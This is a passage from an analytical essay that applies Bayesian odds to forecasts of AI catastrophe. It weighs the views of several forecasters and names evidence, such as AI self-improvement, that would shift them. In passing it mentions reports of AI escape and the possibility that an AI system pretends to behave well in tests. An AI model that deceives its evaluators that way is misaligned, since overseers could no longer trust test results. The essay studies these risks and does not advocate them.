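To get from a probability of 1/22 to Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10 percent, we need evidence that is only 2.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Alexander's range of one in five to one in three requires a ratio between about 5 and 10.5. Both estimates are of the risk of human extinction, which is narrower than civilisation-scale catastrophe, so the required ratios are somewhat higher if we start with a lower figure for extinction.

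It is easy to count the same evidence twice in this calculation. If someone leaves consumer technologies out of the comparison because AI can act on its own goals, that fact has already raised the starting figure, so using it again as evidence counts it twice. Related evidence causes the same problem. Two independent findings that each triple the odds multiply them by nine, but two reports of the same escape should count about as much as one.

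The estimate also has to account for reassuring evidence. If one set of findings multiplies the odds by ten and another divides them by three, the probability ends up at about 14 percent, instead of the 32 percent that the first set alone would give.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not put probabilities on their predictions, but their argument implies a ratio close to 1 for much of the alarming evidence, because they expect capable, unreliable AI in a normal world too. "AI 2027" would give more weight to signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object to the starting figure, because they don't think earlier technologies posed the same problem. An enthusiast who counts 100 comparable technologies would object that 1/22 is far too high.

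### Observations that would move them

An observation can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different things. If both give a 90 percent chance that AI will soon match experts on most benchmarks, seeing it happen doesn't change the odds that either side is right. The failure of the 2025 workshop suggests that many headlines over the next few years will report events that both sides considered about equally likely.

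Self-improvement is more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. They also say that strong AGI deployed within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. METR's result should therefore already make them slightly less confident in their thesis. They would have reason to lose much more confidence if the acceleration continued for several years and appeared in work that is hard to grade, such as choosing which research questions to pursue.

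They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. AI probably matches skilled forecasters, which is consistent with that prediction. A clear and lasting lead over teams of forecasters with good software would refute it.

When "AI 2027" was published, its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025, each had moved between two and four years later. "AI 2027" assumes that automating AI research will greatly speed up progress, and the rest of its forecast depends on that step. If AI companies automated most of their research and progress still did not accelerate much, that would count heavily against the forecast.

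Evidence about speed is less likely to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds, since they would fear superintelligence whenever it arrived. A reliable way to choose an AI system's goals, and to check that they stay the same as it becomes more capable, would bear directly on their argument. Good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence unless researchers could also rule out that the system was pretending.
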